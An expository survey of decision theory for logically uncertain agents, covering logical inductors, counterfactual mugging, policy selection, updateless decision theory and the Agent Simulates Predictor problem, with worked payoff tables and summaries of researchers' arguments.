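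Over many days the price follows what the agent does, so an agent with a different habit would face a different price. The agent never takes this into account when it compares options. A causal decision theorist could still say that the agent is right each day, since it can't change that day's price.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. Suppose the agent plays against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. Both start by cooperating, for a payoff of 2 each. The opponent can't predict when the agent will explore, so the agent gets 3 when it occasionally defects. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with 1.

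Garrabrant points out other problems with exploration. An agent that makes many decisions might cause a disaster by deliberately taking a bad action 1% of the time. An action taken to explore may also be less predictable than the same action taken because it looked best, or may take a different amount of time to compute, so its results can be a poor guide to what would happen if the agent chose it normally.

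Oesterheld and colleagues agree that maximizing expected utility with an inductor's prices fails. Randomizing would help, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. In their own theory, hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it. The agent can keep rejecting it only if following its recommendations yields much less than promised. The theory doesn't require specifying what reward an untaken action would have yielded.

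They prove that if an agent can easily identify an option that yields a reward of at least L whenever taken, the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. The agent therefore learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is reliable, even though the predictor acts first. This guarantee doesn't solve Garrabrant's example, because taking the 5 yields a reward of only 0.006 when the inductor expects the 10.

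### A bit the predictor doesn't know

The second obstacle arises even with a predictor that can foresee exploration. The agent knows a randomly chosen bit b, which is 0 or 1. The predictor is much more powerful and can work out exactly what the agent would do on being told either value, but it doesn't know which value is correct and gives each a probability of one half. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward for being predicted to take the 5 in the case where b is 0:

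Uₙ = (Aₙ + b × 100 × Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | b = 0)) / 1000,

where Qₙ is the predictor's probability. Leaving out exploration, the main policies give these utilities:

| Policy | If b is 0 | If b is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the 5 if b is 0 and the 10 if b is 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

An agent that didn't know the bit b would see that exploring the 5 brought a reward, because the predictor would foresee it, and would learn to take the 5. (Garrabrant writes "10" here, apparently by mistake.) But an agent that knows b nearly always takes the 10. If b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its utility. If b is 1, it does, but the prediction is about what the agent would do if b were 0, and the agent's current action doesn't seem to change that. The agent that knows b therefore averages a utility of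 0.010 when it could average 0.0575.

The agent loses because it follows the fixity premise. It knows that b is 0, so it ignores what its policy would have earned if b had been 1. The independence premise doesn't cause the loss, since the bit doesn't depend on the agent in any sense.

Garrabrant thinks such cases are common. Someone who doesn't know a secret might still act as if they could be hiding one, even if this hurts them somewhat socially, so that their behavior wouldn't reveal when they did know one. Good poker players likewise choose how to play a weak hand partly because of what it lets opponents infer about their strong hands.

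The example also makes the self-trust theorem less helpful to the order view, because the agent trusts its later beliefs without approving of the choices it will base on them. Before the agent learns the bit, it expects its later beliefs about the bit to be more accurate. But it also expects to take the 10 either way, and it would prefer to bind itself now to taking the 5.

A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by being updateless. It would choose the best policy according to its prior probabilities for the bit, which is the last one in the table. Garrabrant sees no way to do this with an inductor. A Bayesian's current beliefs are its prior beliefs conditioned on what it has seen, so it can always return to the prior. An inductor's prices also change as it proves more theorems and takes account of more traders, and they don't come from a single prior. One possible remedy, policy selection,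 uses the prices from an earlier day instead.

### Early forecasts of later decisions

Inductors raise another problem for the order view, because an early stage can predict the decisions of an agent that thinks for much longer. Suppose an agent faces a series of similar problems, thinks for 2ⁿ steps about the nth, and always takes the 10. The sentences "the agent takes the 10 in problem n" are easy to write out, and running the agent would prove each one. By provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even though the agent may take far longer than n days to finish. If the agent always took the 5, the price would approach 0 instead.

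Demski describes this in terms of logical time. An agent can forecast how a problem will turn out by looking at similar problems that are small enough to work through. If an agent settles into a reliable pattern, inductors that have run for a fairly short time can forecast its behavior accurately, even when it uses much more computing power than they do.

This counts against the independence premise, because the forecast comes first but its content depends on how the agent behaves. However, the forecast follows the agent's pattern of choices, so whether the agent influences it depends on how we imagine the agent choosing differently. A single departure in problem n would leave the forecast for that problem unchanged. But if the agent's procedure gave a different answer in all problems of this kind, the forecast would change, because the smaller problems it was based on would also have come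 out differently.

Demski reports that agents built on inductors can also predict one another by studying similar agents. They more or less converge to correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by deviating alone. But each agent considers only the utility of its present decision, even though it learns from many similar ones, and this can leave it worse off in that decision. For example, the only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect.

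Demski's claim that an early forecast must lose some accuracy was wrong for the million additions, but it seems right for forecasts learned from examples. Even when an agent's pattern has no exceptions, an inductor only approaches certainty, and no one can compute in advance how long it will take to get close. If the agent explores unpredictably 1% of the time, the forecast can't be more than 99% accurate. Each decision then adds about 0.08 bits of information, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

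This small loss of accuracy doesn't make the forecast independent of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent that hasn't seen the forecast should one-box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. A predictor that learns from examples could do much better than that. But if the agent works out the forecast before choosing, the forecast is settled, and under the conditional-expectation rule the agent should take both boxes.

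## Choosing a policy from an earlier state of knowledge

An agent that holds settled facts fixed can lose a lot when someone is predicting what it will do. It could instead choose a policy while it knows less and follow it whatever it learns later. Decision theorists usually test this idea with a bet that the agent hears about only after losing it.

### A bet you have already lost

Vladimir Nesov published the problem, called counterfactual mugging, in 2009. The first version used a coin, and *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose an honest and reliable predictor picks the trillionth digit without knowing what it is. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is even, the predictor works out whether you would have paid if told it was odd, and gives you $10,000 if you would have. (Nesov's version swaps odd and even.)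 The predictor now tells you the digit is odd and asks for the money.

Before you knew the digit, you would have given each case a probability of one half. A policy of paying was then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that you know the digit, paying loses you $100. Causal and evidential agents refuse, although both would have committed to paying if they could have done so beforehand. An updateless agent pays because it still uses the first calculation.

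The updateless agent revises the fixity premise rather than rejecting it outright, even though the digit doesn't depend on your choice in any sense. It keeps a version of the order view with an earlier cutoff, on which a fact is fixed only if you settled it before you chose your policy, rather than before you acted. The agent has to evaluate its policies with some set of beliefs, and whatever those beliefs had already settled stays fixed. Suppose the predictor had used the third decimal digit of pi, which is 1. If you knew this when you chose your policy, paying was always going to cost you $100, so an updateless agent would also refuse.

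The early beliefs don't have to be evenly balanced. If they give an even digit a probability of p, paying is the better policy when 10,000p exceeds 100(1 − p), which is true when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. Paying stops being the better policy once the early beliefs give an odd digit a probability of about 99%.

Nesov regards as false the intuition that the trillionth digit differs from a coin here. The intuition is that the coin could have landed the winning way, but an odd digit could never have been even, so you would be paying for a reward that exists only in an impossible world. One commenter asked whether you should also pay if the predictor used the number 0 instead of the digit and asked whether 0 was even. Nesov replied that a distant digit has little to do with most of what you know, so you can imagine changing it alone, but changing whether 0 is even would be much harder because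 it would disturb so much else. According to another comment, the predictor's question has a definite answer if it means "What does your program output when someone tells it that the digit is odd?" The calculations above need only this version of the question. Predictors that try to suppose a different mathematics raise further difficulties.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that it is hard to limit this reasoning to distant digits. Suppose you must write a program now that will face the predictor later. The program will have time to compute the digit, but you don't. Deciding whether it should pay when asked is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 on one result and loses $100 on the other. If you would accept the bet, you should write a program that pays, even though the digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4 by the time it meets the predictor.

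A commenter replied that you learn which of several possible worlds you are in when you see how a coin landed, whereas a proof shows that some of the worlds you were considering were never possible. A proof therefore changes what every policy was worth, including the one you chose. The commenter leaned toward refusing the bet. The argument about the program seems unable to answer this objection, because it only shows what the earlier reasoner wants, which nobody disputes. A later reasoner can admit that it would have accepted the bet and still ask why it should care about a world it has since proved impossible.

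### Letting an early stage choose

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed policy selection, a way to build something like an updateless agent out of a logical inductor. An early stage of the inductor, f(n), chooses the policy for a later stage, n. If f(n) were the square root of n, for example, stage 1,000 would choose the policy for stage 1,000,000.

The early stage picks the policy π that maximizes

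E_f(n)[Uₙ | the agent follows π],

where E_f(n) is the expectation according to the prices at stage f(n). A policy here is a program that takes the prices at stage n and outputs an action. The agent runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the resulting prices to the chosen program, and does what the program outputs.

A policy chosen at an early stage can still use what the agent computes later. Suppose the agent must choose between 0.6 for certain and a distant binary digit of pi, which it can compute at stage n but not at the earlier stage f(n). At stage f(n), the expected value of "always take the 0.6" is 0.6, and that of "always take the digit" is 0.5. The expected value of "take the digit if it turns out at stage n to be 1, and otherwise take the 0.6" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the agent chooses that policy. In the mugging, the expected value of paying is $4,950 at stage f(n), so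 the agent chooses to pay regardless of what it learns at stage n. The agent learns the digit in both problems, but it acts on the digit only where doing so had a higher expected value at stage f(n).

An early stage that didn't know the random bit in Garrabrant's second obstacle could likewise pick the best policy there, which averages 0.0575. Policy selection also learns to take the 10 when offered 5 or 10, since the agent explores different policies and finds out what they yield. The early stage can't predict this exploration, but a predictor with more computing time can, so what the agent learns from it is a better guide to what a policy would yield.

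The list of candidate policies has to grow, or it might never include the best one. But if it grows too fast, the policy with the highest estimate will probably be one whose early estimate is too high, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize. If the list grows more slowly, a trader can profit from the error by betting against the top-ranked policies, which corrects their prices.

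An agent that chooses its policy from an earlier state of knowledge doesn't always pay when asked. In a problem called XOR blackmail, someone who can predict you writes a letter demanding $1,000. They send it if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster is about to happen to you, or you will pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1%. If your policy is to pay, the letter comes whenever there is no disaster, so you have a 99% chance of losing $1,000. If your policy is to refuse, the letter comes only before a disaster, and you never pay. The disaster is equally likely either way, so an agent choosing from the earlier state of knowledge refuses. An evidential agent that has just opened the letter may pay, because paying would be evidence that no disaster is coming.

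Demski is fairly sure that the method fails on a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent is crossing only to explore. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only to explore, so the troll would blow up the bridge and the claim would be true. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and it stays off the bridge except when it explores. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays when the agent finds this proof.

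### When should the early stage choose?

For the mugging, the early stage must be one where the inductor assigns sensible probabilities but hasn't yet computed the digit. Nobody has a principled way to find such a stage. If f(n) is too late, the inductor has already computed the digit, and the agent refuses. If f(n) is too early, the inductor's probabilities may be close to arbitrary, because its guarantees hold only in the long run. For example, it might assign a high probability to the predictor rewarding people who refuse.

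If f grows more slowly, the agent can pay in muggings with digits that are easier to compute, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Demski thinks this trade-off is real. An agent that accepts the bet on such digits must also take crazier possibilities seriously.

Sometimes there may be no early enough stage. Suppose someone creates an agent to plant flowers, and runs its program only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. Once it knows it exists, it has no reason to plant. Policy selection gets the right answer only if the agent chooses its policy at a stage when it doesn't yet know whether it exists, and any axioms about itself or sensory data might already imply that it does.

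A commenter suggested repeating the step, so that stage f(f(n)) would decide how to use stage f(n), which would decide how to use stage n. If f is the square root, stage 1,000 would choose how stage 1,000,000 chooses for stage 1,000,000,000,000. The middle stage could then correct some of the first stage's mistakes, but only if the first stage's choice allowed it, and the first stage has the worst beliefs of the three. Someone would still have to choose the number of levels and their spacing. According to another comment, an agent that updates too little can end up serving beings that nobody thinks exist, and one that updates too much can miss chances to cooperate.

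*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) considers an agent that decides for itself how long to think before it picks a policy. The agent can always choose to wait at an early stage, but it will do so only if it realizes how poor its beliefs are, which logical induction doesn't guarantee. Demski had suggested in 2017 that there may be no correct stage at which to choose. The same problem looks different to reasoners with different amounts of computing power, and there is no special reason to treat any one of their views as the right one.

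### Handing control to a stronger agent

Garrabrant explains why choosing a policy this way is harder for logic than for observations. In the usual models of updateless choice, an agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by looking. It is as clever at the start as it will ever be, so it can list what to do after each possible observation and later just follow the list. An agent that is still learning mathematics gets cleverer over time. It can't list at the start everything it might later prove, so it has to choose a program for its later self to run without understanding everything the program will do. Garrabrant sees this as a problem of delegation, like that of a person directing an AI system more capable than they are.

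The mugging is an easy case of delegation. The early stage wants its successor to be believed about the digit, but doesn't want the successor to act on the fact that paying now would lose $100 and gain nothing. It can give the right instruction because it can describe the whole problem in advance, which it couldn't do if only its successor were able to understand the problem.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent would leave its later decisions alone even if it could rewrite them. They prove results for two versions of Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). The later version, UDT 1.1, picks a whole policy at once. They show that it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behavior. For every policy that involves rewriting, another produces the same behavior without it and so has the same payoff. The proof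 is short because UDT 1.1 makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust or distrust.

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, picks one action at a time, using its original beliefs to judge what would follow from taking that action in that situation. It can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you press a red or a green button, forget doing so, and then choose again, knowing that this is the second time. You get $10 if you press green both times, $5 if you press red both times, and nothing otherwise. If you think the chance that you press green the other time is below one third, you expect to get more by pressing red. An agent that expected this kind of failure would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

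The first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that such problems don't arise. In a second theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule without knowing which actions the rule will produce, but this theorem also needs strong assumptions. Each rewrite may change only one action, and the agent must be able to tell how good its best later action will be before it knows what that action is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

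All these results take the agent's original beliefs as given. Demski and colleagues call the early beliefs of an agent that is still learning mathematics "terrible", and conjecture that further constraints on a logical inductor would give a similar theorem for such an agent. One obstacle is that a policy has to specify what to do for each set of prices the later stage might have, but a sentence that lists all those prices is far longer than any sentence the early stage has priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this obstacle, though others remain.

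### Learning what the predictor will hold constant

An updateless agent doesn't always do best by choosing as early as possible. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example with two random bits. If the second bit is 0, a predictor asks you for $1. If it is 1, the predictor gives you $2, provided that you would have paid. Before this happens, you may look at the first bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the second bit 75% of the time.

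If you always pay, you earn 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. But when the first bit is 0, the second bit is probably 0 too, and paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. When the first bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. You therefore do better to look at the first bit and pay only if it is 1, which earns 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625 on average.

The calculation assumes that the predictor leaves the first bit alone. When the second bit is 1, the predictor has to ask what you would have done if it had been 0, and you have to know what it supposes about the first bit. If it always supposes that the first bit was 0 as well, the results change:

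| Policy | Predictor keeps the first bit as it was | Predictor supposes that the first bit was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |

In the right-hand column, paying when the first bit is 1 earns you nothing, because the predictor only checks what you would do after seeing a 0. An agent that looked at the first bit and then treated it as fixed would earn $0.625 in the first version. In the second version, it would refuse to pay whichever bit it saw, and earn nothing.

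The example suggests that an agent should first learn whatever the predictor will hold constant, and then choose a policy for everything else. Learning these facts can't lower the agent's expected payoff, because whatever the agent learns, the best policy given that knowledge is at least as good as the one it would have chosen without it. The proof relies on ordinary probability, so it doesn't quite carry over to logical inductors.

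Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and gives $100 on tails if you would have paid. You watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. If the predictor predicts what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages your behavior over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay even after a hundred heads in a row.

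Under this rule, unlike the order view, whether an agent should treat a fact as fixed depends on what the predictor does with it, and when the fact is computed doesn't matter in itself. The rule seems right when there is one predictor and the agent knows its method. But an agent usually has to decide what to learn before it knows who will predict it, and two predictors might hold different facts constant.

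### The case for a trade-off

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless agents built from logical inductors, argued in 2024 that no agent can get the full benefits of both learning and not updating. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might help you with other mathematics, and so with many tasks you can't foresee. But if you let your later choices depend on the digit, you will refuse to pay when it is odd, and you lose a policy worth $4,950. The same tradeoff applies to every other fact you might learn.

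Soto argues that learning everything and deciding afterward what to use doesn't solve the problem, because how you decide will itself depend on what you have learned. If it doesn't, you are back to not updating. You could get around this if you knew exactly when each fact would be useful, but agents rarely do. For example, if you needed the digit only to answer a question on a quiz show, you could commit to computing it, answering, and then forgetting it.

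Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to stay ignorant. Such an agent reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so information can't hurt it unless someone punishes it for knowing. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but said the trade-off is over whether to let an action depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this from a prior that may be badly wrong.

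Yudkowsky and Soto disagree less on this point than they first appear to. Yudkowsky is right that if the prior is good and covers every possibility, deciding in advance how to react to each discovery loses nothing by the prior's own standards. Soto's trade-off arises because real reasoners have poor priors. Soto argues about what such reasoners should expect, and doesn't claim to have proved that no cleverer design could avoid the trade-off.

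Another reader proposed a compromise in which agents update on what they compute but not on what they observe. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid thinking. The hitchhiker would still pay, since she has only observed that she is in town, but she would refuse to pay in a mugging decided by a digit of pi. The order view would then be right about logical facts and wrong about observations. The reader accepted the loss because muggings over digits seem rare.

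Soto answered that similar situations may be common when agents bargain, and that there is no sharp boundary between computing and observing. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* illustrates the second point with a safe that contains an ordinary object and whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. You are uncertain about the object in the ordinary way, but you remove the uncertainty by calculating. The compromise needs to specify how to treat cases like this one, though a rule can be useful even if some cases are unclear.

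### How long should an old prior count?

Demski once treated updateless choice as the ideal but has come to doubt that an agent should keep the same prior forever. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which the predictor returns every week and always uses the same coin toss. You lost the toss, so you pay $100 each time. If you had won, you would be getting $10,000 a week. The calculation is the same every week, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000 for the sake of a world it knows isn't real. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, and even more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin toss.

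Demski's second example is about the prior itself. Suppose your prior gave you a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. You know you were born on Earth. Judged by your prior, a policy of paying in muggings on Earth is worth half of $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth half of the lizards' reward. If that reward is more than $4,950, you should refuse on Earth, even though you know you will never receive it. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what its world is like, and a broad prior will include many worlds like Lizard World.

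One remedy Demski considers is Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses as an updateless agent would, but with the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), which keeps moving forward as t increases. Each fact therefore becomes fixed some time after the agent learns it. The agent would pay the predictor for a while and eventually stop.

Such an agent is inconsistent over time, because its earlier self would prefer that it keep paying and would rewrite it if it could. Demski, who doesn't fully endorse the remedy, replies that this matters only if we should trust the earlier self's prior. In a puzzle, we stipulate that the coin is fair and that the agent knows this, but an agent in the world has to learn which prior to use, and it would be odd for it to ignore what it learns.

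Garrabrant and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor have both suggested treating the prior as the result of a bargain between hypotheses. A hypothesis that agreed to give up $100 once so that another could gain $10,000 might not agree to do so every week forever. But the hypothesis that pays in a mugging gets nothing back, so it would have no reason to agree even once unless the payment were part of a larger deal. Demski regards the idea as still a sketch.

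LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the term "open-minded updatelessness" for approaches that let some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence. The term comes from Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), which deals with possibilities an agent had not thought of when it formed its prior. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of this at the start, then follows the policy that looks best under that prior.

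Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if neither does. She believes the other driver can predict her and will swerve if she is certain to keep going, so she plans to keep going. Then she sees that the other driver isn't swerving, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. Suppose she decides that she should have given a probability of one half from the start to the other driver being crazy. Keeping going would then have been worth −5, and swerving when she sees the other driver isn't swerving would have been worth −1, so she swerves. She would swerve at any probability above 10%.

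An ordinary driver who foresees this can exploit her by refusing to swerve, which makes her think of crazy drivers and give way. If she had ignored the new possibility, no ordinary driver would have tried this, but she would have crashed into every crazy one. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from such exploitation. They prefer to follow the best policy. Soto doubts that this removes the trade-off, since an agent still has to use its present knowledge to judge which commitments to leave open.

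### Choosing which earlier self to follow

In 2024 Diffractor published a series of posts about UDT1.01, an algorithm that evaluates each kind of effect using the agent's beliefs from a different time, instead of selecting a policy at a single early stage. For effects in the future, the agent uses its current beliefs. For effects on an earlier self, such as whether Ekman will pick up the hitchhiker, it uses that earlier self's beliefs. For effects in a branch that it now knows isn't real, such as the one where the digit is even, it uses the beliefs of the last self that didn't yet know which branch was real. Roughly, it defers to the most recent self that could still have made a commitment and hadn't yet seen how things turned out.

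In the mugging, this earlier self knows everything you learned before you found out the digit, so its beliefs should be much better than those of a stage early enough to suit every problem. Its commitment also isn't absolute, and can be outweighed if paying turns out to do far more harm than your earlier self expected.

The earlier self must have opinions about situations it never considered. Diffractor would let the later agent question its earlier beliefs, with thinking time proportional to the question's length. Writing "one trillion" takes only a dozen or so digits, so a question about the trillionth digit of pi gives the earlier self too little time to compute the answer, and the agent pays. If the predictor bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the earlier self sees the answer at once, and the agent refuses. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about 2 + 2 = 4, but it depends on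 how the predictor phrases the question. A predictor that took months to specify a digit by counting "1 + 1 + 1" would give the earlier self enough time to compute it.

Diffractor designed a type of logical inductor that can answer such questions, but hasn't managed to combine it with UDT1.01. The inductor's early beliefs about extremely long questions are bound to be poor. The agent would have to assume that its actions in very distant situations hardly affect its early selves, so that it could safely ignore their beliefs.

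UDT1.01 also gives a reason to put off decisions in most cases. An agent that waits can pick whichever action looks best after more thought, and it normally expects this to be at least as good as any action it could commit to now. Waiting can be worse if the later self is likely to misjudge the consequences, or if the other party can see a commitment made now but can't work out what the agent would decide after thinking for longer.

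## Fast agents facing slow predictors

A slow predictor, which has less computing time than the agent it predicts, can be in this position. It may be able to work out the agent's early decisions, but it can't follow a long calculation the agent does later. Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem built around this difference. The payoffs are the usual ones, but the agent has the predictor's code and enough time to run it, so it can find out what is in the opaque box before it chooses.

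The case of a fast agent facing a slow predictor is the main test of the independence premise, the claim that a fact computed before a decision doesn't depend on that decision. The predictor computes its forecast first, and the agent then computes the same forecast before choosing. If the forecast still depends on the agent's decision, the premise is false.

Gary Drescher thought of the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, and Vladimir Slepnev posted a version of it in 2011. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by the pseudonymous writer orthonormal, introduces it as a case in which extra computing power seems to hurt the agent. An agent too slow to run the predictor's code faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where it can take one box and get the million. A commenter on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* believes Drescher was trying to capture something about bargaining,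 where a player who can foresee a rival's demand may give in to it.

### How a slow predictor can foresee a fast agent

A predictor may be able to foresee what an agent will do even without time to run it, because a short proof can establish what a long calculation will output, as the formula did for the million additions. In orthonormal's version, both the predictor and the agent search for proofs.

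The predictor searches proofs up to a fixed length. If it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, it fills the opaque box. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. The agent can search for much longer. It looks for a proof that one of its actions would yield $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor makes up for its shorter search with stronger axioms. It uses standard set theory, which proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, while the agent uses only Peano arithmetic.

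The predictor can now prove what the agent will do by considering two cases. If the box is full, the agent can prove this by tracing the predictor's search step by step, since the search was finite. It then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, the agent traces the search again, proves that taking both yields $1,000, and takes both. (The stronger axioms let the predictor rule out that the agent will first come across a misleading proof of a higher payoff.) This proof that the agent two-boxes either way is short because it doesn't follow the agent's calculations in detail. The predictor therefore finds it and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

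Orthonormal also considers the reverse arrangement, in which the agent has the stronger axioms but a limited search, and the predictor has Peano arithmetic and unlimited time. This agent can't run the predictor's search to the end, but it can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. It therefore proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. It can't prove that two-boxing yields more, so it one-boxes and finds the box full. This agent gets a thousand times as much money as the agent with more time. The two agents also differ in their axioms, so speed isn't the only possible explanation.

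A commenter pointed out that the fast agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable, so perhaps it is right to two-box. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would yield $0 and doesn't prove it would yield $1,000,000.

### One inductor stopped at two stages

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a version of the problem in which the agent and predictor don't differ in their axioms. A logical inductor with enough computing time learns to trust what stronger axioms prove, so only computing time matters. The predictor runs an inductor to stage f(n), and the agent runs the same inductor to the much later stage n. For example, the predictor might stop at stage 1,000 and the agent at stage 1,000,000.

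Let p be the inductor's price at stage f(n) for the sentence "the agent one-boxes". The predictor puts p × $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The agent passes through stage f(n) on its way to stage n, so it knows p when it chooses.

As in the ordinary problem, two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever p is, so an agent that computes p and picks the best response to it always takes both boxes. But the inductor learns this pattern over a series of such problems, and p falls toward 0. When p reaches 0.001, the agent gets $2,000 per problem, and it eventually gets about $1,000. If an agent reliably one-boxes, p rises toward 1 and the agent eventually gets about $1,000,000 per problem.

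An agent could also one-box only some of the time, using a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee. If it one-boxes with frequency q, p approaches q, and the agent's average payoff is

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000.

Each percentage point of two-boxing earns the agent $10 from the clear box but costs it $10,000 from the opaque one, so the agent does best by always one-boxing.

The predictor might instead use a cutoff, putting in the full million if p is at least 95% and nothing otherwise. The agent can then afford to two-box occasionally:

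| How often the agent one-boxes | Average if the box holds p × $1,000,000 | Average with a 95% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 96% of the time | $960,040 | $1,000,040 |
| Just over 95% of the time | $950,050 | $1,000,050 |
| 94% of the time | $940,060 | $60 |
| Never | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Since p only approaches the true frequency, the agent should keep its one-boxing frequency some way above the cutoff. Each extra percentage point of one-boxing costs it $10, while falling below the cutoff costs it the million.

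The agent could also use its speed to make itself hard to predict. Suppose the box holds p × $1,000,000 and the agent one-boxes only when p is below 0.5. A confident forecast would then always be wrong. As with a sentence about its own price, p would approach 0.5, and the agent would one-box about half the time and receive about $500,500 on average. This is far more than it would get by always picking the best response to p, but only about half of what it could get by being predictable.

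### What the forecast depends on

The forecast comes before the choice in clock time, in running time and in the inductor's stages, and the agent has settled what the forecast is by the time it chooses. Yet p is near 1 if the agent has one policy and near 0 if it has another. In the proof-based version, the predictor's proof starts from the agent's rule for responding to what it learns about the box. The independence premise is therefore false if "depends on a decision" includes depending on the policy that produces the decision.

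Like other forecasts that an inductor learns from a pattern, this one wouldn't change because of a single departure. If an agent has one-boxed for so long that p is 0.999 and then unpredictably takes both boxes once, it gets $1,000,000 instead of $999,000. A causal decision theorist can say that the order view is right about each act, and that the example shows only that some dispositions are profitable.

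Functional decision theorists would reply that a deterministic agent can't depart from its policy just once while its program stays the same. If it takes both boxes in this problem, its program always had that output on this input, and a good enough predictor might have found that out. This seems right for the predictor that searches for proofs about the agent's code. It is less convincing for an inductor that has only learned from similar problems, which would miss an exception it couldn't infer from them.

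### The case for taking both boxes

The case for two-boxing is stronger here than in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. In one familiar argument, a friend can see inside the opaque box. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she will tell you that you'd be richer taking both boxes. A one-boxer can answer that you don't have her information, and that your own choice is good evidence about what she sees. But an agent that has run the predictor's code has her information. Its choice no longer gives it any evidence about the box, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both. An agent that one-boxes knows that it is giving up $1,000 and that the opaque box would hold the same amount if it took both.

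Agent Simulates Predictor may also be an unfair problem. No agent could do well in every problem, because a problem could punish every agent that doesn't pick the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem on the grounds that its predictor responds only to the agent's choice. Chris Leong argues in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* that this defense fails when the predictor is slow. If two agents both one-box, one after a short argument and the other after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, only the first can be sure of finding the million, so the payoff depends on how the agent thinks. One commenter had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for updateless agents and found that Agent Simulates Predictor didn't fit into any of them.

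Another question is how weak a predictor can be before the agent should ignore it. In the extreme case, the "predictor" is a single line of code that always forecasts two-boxing, with a note claiming that the forecast is based only on knowledge of what the agent will do. No agent should one-box because of this program. If a predictor that can barely follow the agent is only slightly better, it isn't obvious why the agent should give up $1,000 because of it.

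The charge of unfairness is weaker for the inductor version. Another commenter on Leong's question imagined a long series of these problems, in which the predictor can learn from the earlier ones. If the agent sticks to a policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's code looks like, so only the policy affects the payoff in the long run. Before the predictor has learned the policy, an agent with complicated code could still lose out.

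Another reply is that the agent made its real choice earlier. If the forecast was already determined when the agent ran the predictor's code, then so was the agent's response, because both follow from programs that existed beforehand. The outcome depended on how the agent's program would respond to a full box, and we can ask which response would have been best to have before either program ran. Agent Simulates Predictor then becomes Newcomb's problem with a visible box, where the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to see the million and still leave the $1,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 gets $1,000,000, and one whose policy is to take it gets $1,000. The hitchhiker who can see the town is in the same position.

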